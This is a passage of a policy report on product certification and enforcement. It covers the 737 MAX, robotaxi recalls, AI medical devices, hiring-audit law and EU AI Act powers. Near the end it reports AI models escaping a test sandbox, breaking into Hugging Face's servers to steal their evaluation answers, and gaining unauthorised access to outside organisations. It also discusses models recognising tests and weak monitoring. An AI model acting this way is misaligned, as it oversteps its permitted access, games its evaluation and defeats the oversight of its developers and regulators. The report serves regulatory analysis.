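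MCAS became more powerful after Boeing first assessed its safety. In the original design, it worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US transport department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known.

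The FAA authorises selected employees of a manufacturer to verify compliance on its behalf, so many of the people checking the 737 MAX worked for Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents several cases in which these representatives did not pass important information to the FAA. In 2013 one agreed with a plan to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training by presenting MCAS as part of an older function. In 2016 another raised concerns within Boeing, but not with the FAA, about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data.

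Boeing also had a test result that contradicted its safety argument. The company expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, and federal guidelines assume that they respond within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots needed more than ten seconds and considered the outcome "catastrophic". No rule required Boeing to report this result to the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which then crashed, killing 157 people.

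The aircraft did have a stop function, two switches that cut the electric power MCAS used to move the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, according to their country's investigators, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An inspector who tested only whether the switches cut the power would have passed the switches.

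After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The MAX returned to service in the United States from late 2020 with software that compares readings from two sensors and activates only once each time they detect a problem. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars, about 70% of it as compensation for airlines, under a settlement that deferred a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

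Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report, partly to support new legislation. But they had about 600,000 pages of records, and a later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, reached similar conclusions. According to the trade publication AVweb, the audit found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the auditors also thought that Boeing's arrangements did not make the delegated staff independent enough.

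The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained a draft survey of employees in the FAA's safety organisation. In it, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work, 49% did not believe anyone would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues kept quiet.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and a manufacturer that interferes with these employees' work can be fined. Before the FAA delegates any findings on a new critical feature, it must review the assumptions made about how pilots will behave. Each rule closely matches something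 that went wrong with MCAS.

The main failure was that a major change to the system did not trigger a proper reassessment. A provider could make the same mistake with an agent that could only propose refunds when it was assessed but later gained permission to pay them. Under internal control, the provider's own employees would decide whether the change needed a new assessment, without even the distant supervision that the FAA gave Boeing's staff.

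### How far three failures can be generalised

These three cases are on record because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often certification fails. When an auditor asks for the invoices in time, or an engineer corrects a design fault before anyone outside the company hears of it, there is no court judgment to study. If an inquiry found that auditors had overlooked a strange purchasing record, it would also help to know how many honest manufacturers had equally strange records. Warning signs are much easier to recognise once the fraud is known, as TÜV's point about ordinary rupture rates illustrates.

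The record also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. Volkswagen's software might have stayed secret longer if a research group had not paid for road tests of three cars. Counting known scandals could therefore make certification look better or worse than it is. The cases do show that each type of failure is possible, even when the assessor follows the prescribed procedure.

Airliner certification failed with the 737 MAX, but over the long run it has been one of the most successful certification regimes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 how likely an airline passenger was to die in an accident or attack. Worldwide, there was one death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both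 MAX crashes.

Delegation alone is therefore a poor explanation for the crashes, since US regulators relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer. How those employees were appointed and supervised probably mattered more. The FAA used to appoint them itself and deal with them directly. Under the system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers. The 2020 law restored some of the FAA's earlier control.

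Certification does not explain all of the long improvement in aviation safety. Pilot training, air traffic control, navigation and maintenance also improved, and the death rates do not separate their effects. Aviation also has an unusually good way of learning from accidents. Independent investigators examine each major crash using flight recorders and publish their findings, and regulators can then order a correction to every aircraft of that type. Because airlines count their flights, researchers can calculate an accident rate. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider investigates its own serious incidents and does not have to publish how many tasks its agents have completed.

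## Records from automated vehicles, medical AI and audit mandates

Independent investigations and usage figures make aviation's safety record measurable. AI products rarely have either, even where their makers already have legal duties. But driverless cars, medical devices with AI and hiring software have been sold under such duties for several years, which is long enough to see which duties anyone could check.

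### Approving a driverless car

In the United States, no authority approves a car model for safety before it goes on sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, none of which tests how well software drives. After the sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Since June 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It does not require them to report how far their cars have driven, so crash rates per mile cannot be calculated from the reports alone. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, the agency is taking comments on an update until at least July 2027.

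The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom require an authority to approve each type of car before release, and they recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 United Nations agreement. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, its first regulation for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human, record safety data on board and keep monitoring performance after release. The regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because member countries have six months to object from the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent them on 30 July. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after its article.

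A parallel set of UN rules covers countries such as the United States that do not use the approval system. According to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these rules are built around a safety case and set no single performance threshold. Japan's representative explained, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, that both these rules and Regulation 185 rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. An approval authority will therefore have to make many of the same judgments as an assessor under the AI Act.

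Governments were already finding gaps in autumn 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper that found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to choosing the manoeuvre, so investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers manage their AI, partly to avoid approving each model update again. That would be cheaper, but nobody would have to examine the updated system itself, which is also the flaw in the Commission's Omnibus proposal.

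The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires approval before release. Reed and colleagues say it certifies both vehicles and their operators, with what is effectively a driving test for the vehicle. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents independently.

| | United States | UN Regulation 185 | UK Act of 2024 |
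|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before release | The manufacturer | A national approval authority | The government, which also licenses some operators |
| Standard of driving | No federal standard | At least a competent human driver | At least a careful and competent human driver |
| Main checks after release | Crash reports, defect investigations, recalls | Monitoring, incident reports, on-board data | Monitoring, independent inspectors, criminal penalties |
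| Status in December 2026 | In force | Countries may still object | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

Only the American column has produced a long record for driverless cars, so the evidence on approval before release is mostly still to come.

The UN papers also show how hard it is to define a stop function for something that is moving. A car that gave up control whenever its user pressed a button could crash if the user was asleep. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group warned that the text could be misread as requiring this. They proposed that the car should hand over control only to someone able to drive, and otherwise bring itself to a state of reduced risk, such as standing still. British officials separately defined "remote termination", which disables automated driving until someone lifts the order. An AI agent would likewise need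 a function that brings it to a safe stop and another that keeps it off until someone lifts the order.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was the software's standard way of reaching a safe state.

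California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not told them what it showed. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company paid NHTSA $1.5 million in 2024, and later that year admitted filing a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

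The suspension worked because California requires a permit and Cruise ran every car itself, so an order to one company took the whole driverless fleet off the state's roads. The federal government had issued no permit that it could withdraw. The suspension damaged Cruise far more than the fines, which were trivial for a company that had spent billions of dollars.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how the software responds to a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Confirming the repair on the road would take 30 million to 300 million miles of driving without such a crash, by the 3/p rule for trials with no failures. The only practical way to test it was in simulation, which Cruise ran itself.

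### Recalls by remote update

Owners used to take recalled cars to a garage. Manufacturers can now correct software over the internet, and the legal recall then mostly consists of filing a notice and reporting how many cars received the update.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Pulling over after a collision when it should have stayed put |
| Tesla, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | Too few safeguards against drivers misusing Autopilot |
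| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers |
| Zoox, December 2025 | 332 | Crossing the centre line near junctions |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |

The number of vehicles in a robotaxi recall is a poor measure of danger. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single fault leads to a recall of the whole fleet. A company that files a recall for every small fault will also have a worse record than one that corrects faults quietly.

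Tesla's recall was by far the largest. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. Tesla disagreed that there was a defect but sent out an update with more warnings and checks on the driver's attention. Recalling the two million cars through garages would have taken many months.

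In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the update had worked. It had found further crashes among updated cars, and by the time it wrote to Tesla in May it had counted 20. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars could mean that the update had failed or that it had prevented hundreds of others. To find out, NHTSA needed the distance driven on Autopilot before and after the update, which only Tesla had.

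Even the crash count was incomplete. Tesla learns of most crashes through the car's data connection, usually when an airbag or a similar device has deployed. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A car can also lose its connection in the crash.

Remote updates let a company correct a fault before any authority has heard of it. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise the lights of emergency vehicles, and NHTSA wrote to ask why it had not filed a recall. Waymo finished changing how its software handles gates and chains in December 2024, about five months before it filed a recall. The early correction was good for passengers, but the faulty version was off the road by the time of the recall notice, so outsiders could not compare the two versions in traffic.

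Waymo's school bus recall is the clearest case of a correction that outsiders could check. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had changed its software. Waymo then filed a recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. The district could count violations because its buses had cameras. Few people affected by an AI system have their own equipment to record its mistakes.

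None of this shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and a 2025 study by its own researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a driver. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. The benchmark depends on judgments about which human crashes to include, but other researchers can at least dispute it. They can't do that when a company keeps its mileage secret.

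Regulators may be able to rely less on crashes, which are rare, by tracking warning signs such as the distance to the car ahead. The European Commission tested these signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best sign scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The records came from human drivers, so an automated car might fail without giving the same signs.

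### Recalls of AI medical devices

The denominator is much better defined for medical devices, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of them with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events, 109 of which concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. More than half of the events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

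About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). This route generally requires the maker to show that a device is similar to one already on sale, and it does not require a prospective trial on patients. The 43% may overstate how early recalls tend to come, because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The study's survival curve, which allows for this, shows 3.4% of devices recalled in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The risk was therefore highest in the first year, when devices were first used on patients and in hospitals outside their test data.

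Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for specialty, period and type of company. For devices made by publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But the study did not adjust for sales, and large companies sell more units and have bigger compliance departments, so faults in their devices may be more likely to be discovered.

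A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between validation and recalls. It followed 903 devices until August 2024. By then, 43 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
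| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is large, but it shrinks once the model accounts for other features. Devices with missing information then had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of those with a study, with a range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no effect. Ren and colleagues still report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above one, and most researchers would ask for stronger evidence.

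Whether a product included hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Some of the recalls may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. Makers of software-only products may also correct them without calling the change a recall, and Lee and colleagues note that their count leaves out such updates. FDA change plans could make such corrections more common.

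Reports from users gave little warning. Ren and colleagues searched both the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Doctors have little reason to report a wrong scan reading that they overrule, and may never learn that a reading they accepted was wrong. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the first study's figures, although the researchers had taken them from the FDA's public records.

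### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried to regulate software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that uses such a tool to pay for an independent audit of racial and gender bias every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects each group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the audit reveals severe bias.

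*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students looked for these documents a few months later, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study could not establish how many employers broke the law, so the 95% figure cannot be read as a violation rate. The duty applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one gives the software's score slightly more weight. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. When the researchers wrote to employers,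 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell a violation from an exemption.

The published audits may not be representative. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Only 9 of 386 published ratios were below that level. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The city's fines could reach at most 547,500 dollars a year, while a bad audit could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. A duty to publish works badly if employers that comply take a greater legal risk than those that don't.

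New York City relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city had received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline reached the right department.

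The most useful part of New York State's audit of Local Law 144 enforcement repeated the city's own review of 32 companies. City officials had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says officials had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing. They could check existing documents but had no method for identifying required ones that were missing. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

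The AI Act's registration duty avoids part of this problem, because an authority can at least find and dispute a provider's claim that its hiring tool poses no significant risk. But a provider that describes its product as something other than a hiring tool registers nothing. Authorities would have to look for such products themselves, for example by asking large employers what software they use.

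### What developers of agents disclose

Developers of general-purpose agents have mostly had no duty to publish anything about the agents' safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclosed anyway. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no third-party testing for 23. They judged 13 of the agents among the most autonomous, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. For the other nine, developers disclosed at most tests of the underlying model.

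The researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent for several autonomous products, including agents from Alibaba, HubSpot and IBM. Some business platforms offered only a switch that stops all agents at once. A customer with one misbehaving agent and fifty others processing orders would hesitate to use it.

The index has the same limit as the New York study, since an undocumented stop button may still exist and an unpublished test may have been thorough. The 30 agents were also chosen from well-known products, so the proportions don't describe the whole market. But failing to document a stop function is a fault in itself, because anyone who needs to stop the agent must be able to find the function quickly.

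### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

A few developers let outsiders examine their safety documents before any law obliges them to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In one part, it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). The argument is a kind of safety case with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting without being noticed. Later claims concern how likely hidden misalignment is and whether safeguards would contain it. Some claims are worded more strongly than others. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model turned out to be severely misaligned across all situations.

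METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also will not last long, because the developer is working to remove those limits and would have to make the argument again for each new model.

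The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even with this limited access, they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An authority that read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

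METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It disagreed on a point that outsiders could hardly have raised, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

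Greater access came with less freedom to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A notified body would face less of this conflict because it can report confidential findings to an authority without publishing them. Anthropic's reviewers had no such authority to report to, and readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

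## Enforcement powers and their first uses against AI developers

METR had to accept the conditions Anthropic set for its reviews, but a public authority has legal powers to demand documents, test a system itself and order its maker to stop supplying it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for banned practices, transparency duties and general-purpose models. Authorities can't enforce the high-risk duties until December 2027, so no authority has yet used these powers over a missing or faulty conformity assessment. The first cases concern developers of the most capable models, which don't need a conformity assessment.

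### What each power depends on

The Act has a "hybrid enforcement model" (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the AI systems that the Omnibus assigned to it.

| Power | Over AI systems | Over general-purpose models | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
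| Refuse market access | Refusal of a certificate, where the law requires one, or a ban on supply | Urgent interim order | Evidence of a fault before the product spreads |
| Demand documents | Request or binding decision | Request backed by fines | Honest and complete records |
| Examine the product | Data, explanations and, as a last resort, source code | The model, its weights and its source code | Staff who can test it |
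| Inspect premises | Business premises in the EU | No express power | Premises in the EU |
| Order correction | Yes | Yes, as a "request" backed by fines | Someone able to change the running copies |
| Withdraw or recall | Yes | Yes, as a "request" backed by fines | Control over the copies, or users' cooperation |
| Fine | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Money the authority can reach |
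| Daily penalty | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, from the AI Office | None clearly granted | Money the authority can reach |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the Omnibus, sets out the AI Office's powers over AI systems in Articles 75 to 75c. The Office's officials may enter a firm's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the firm resists. They may do this only at premises in the EU, so they cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. The Office can also order a firm to explain its system and to preserve data, which is useful when an agent's memory would otherwise change during the investigation.

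A firm may ignore a simple request for information, but it must obey a request made by formal decision. The fine for ignoring the decision can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, while the fine for a false or incomplete answer can reach only 1% or 7.5 million euros. A firm with something to hide may therefore prefer a misleading answer, such as Cruise's incomplete crash reports, to a refusal, especially if the answer also conceals the original breach.

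Article 99 sets the fines for AI systems. The highest tier, 7% of turnover or 35 million euros, is for banned practices, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. Breaches of most other duties, including the high-risk ones once they apply, fall into the 3% tier. The cap is the higher of the two figures for large firms and the lower for small firms and start-ups. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to somewhat larger firms for all but the highest tier. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros would risk a fine of at most 60,000 euros for skipping a conformity assessment. If skipping it saved 40,000 euros, the authority would need a 67% chance of catching the breach for the fine alone to deter it. For such firms, the threat of having to take the product off the market matters more than the fine.

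The AI Office can add a daily penalty if a firm defies an order, refuses an inspection or breaks a binding commitment. The Omnibus limits the penalty to 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This wording is ambiguous, but the natural reading is average daily turnover, because 5% of annual turnover per day would add up to a firm's whole annual turnover in 20 days.

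For a firm with a turnover of 1 billion euros, the limit is about 137,000 euros a day. That would not be enough to stop the agent in the earlier example, which earned its provider 200,000 euros a day. Even after a fixed fine of 30 million euros, the firm would profit if it kept the agent running for about 16 months. A daily penalty based on turnover works well when the unlawful product is a small part of the business, but may fail when it makes up most of the business.

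National authorities have a quicker procedure for dangerous systems. Under Article 79, an authority that finds both a risk and a breach must require the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the firm does nothing, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country. The AI Office, by contrast, has up to four months just to tell a national authority whether it will act on that authority's request.

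### Frontier models need no certificate

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products, including agents. Its provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider doesn't have to complete a conformity assessment, either internally or through a notified body, before releasing the model.

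Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

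Once the European Commission decides to check a provider's compliance, it can demand the provider's documentation and any further information it needs for the assessment (*Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act). Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This is far more than a notified body normally gets under Annex VII, where access to the trained model is a last resort. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. This makes it harder for the provider to prepare a model for the test, but not for the model to recognise that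 it is being tested.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and applies the same cap to fines for false answers and for refusing access. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to calculate an amount, but grants only a power to fine, so the Commission would probably have trouble imposing daily penalties. This gives it less financial leverage over a developer that refuses to withdraw a model than over one that refuses to withdraw an agent.

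In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has evidence that appears to show an infringement and a risk of serious damage. No court has ruled on whether this power is valid. A provider might argue that the Commission has given itself the power, because Article 101 authorises it to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request the same restriction.

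### How the frontier-model laws compare

The EU's voluntary code of practice specifies some details that the Act leaves open. Three American states have passed their own laws for the largest developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU model rules and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
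|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Document the model, and for systemic risk also evaluate it and reduce the risk | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework |
| Outside check | Evaluation by the Commission if it chooses; the code also calls for external evaluators, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
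| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The audits start in 2028 and are the closest thing in these four regimes to a compulsory third-party assessment, but they are not a condition for releasing a model. If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the Gujarat trial gives good reason to have someone else repeat part of the audit.

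A developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 300 million euros in the EU, while a first violation in New York would cost it at most 1 million dollars. For a company of that size, the New York fine works mainly through publicity. But a short reporting deadline can be useful even with a small fine, because an agent that has broken into one firm's servers can reach many more in 15 days, and those firms may need the warning.

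California also explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Whether the EU's Act covers such use is disputed, and the first cases depended on that question almost immediately.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment. The Next Web reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in a separate incident that summer.

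The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 firms about copyright. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

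The news agency dpa-AFX reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The European Commission also convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss loss of control of models.

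In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions as reported by the news outlet Rapporteur:

- How many incidents happened, and where was the EU affected?
- How have the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since?
- What do they know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor?

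These are sensible questions, but the firms under investigation supply the answers. The Commission can compare those answers with records from Hugging Face and other victims, which gives it better evidence than a self-assessment alone. It would learn of an incident that no outsider noticed only if the developer chose to report it or an employee used the AI Office's confidential whistleblower channel.

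The companies may also have a legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think it does not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) examined arguments on both sides before the incidents.

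The exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory. An intrusion into a company's live servers takes place in real conditions, but neither developer intended its model to leave the test environment. The Commission may have a better argument if it relies on the duties attached to models already on sale rather than regulation of the test. A developer that sells models with systemic risk must manage those risks and keep the models secure, and an escape is evidence of how well it does so. That would justify the request for information even if the test were exempt. It would be a weaker basis for a fine over the escape, particularly if the escaped model was not yet on sale.

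By late November, about four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to move on to evaluations, then to fines and removal from the market if necessary. Moving more slowly isn't necessarily a failure, since the Commission needs evidence that will hold up in court and must give a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before imposing a fine. But a model can be several versions old by the time the procedure ends.

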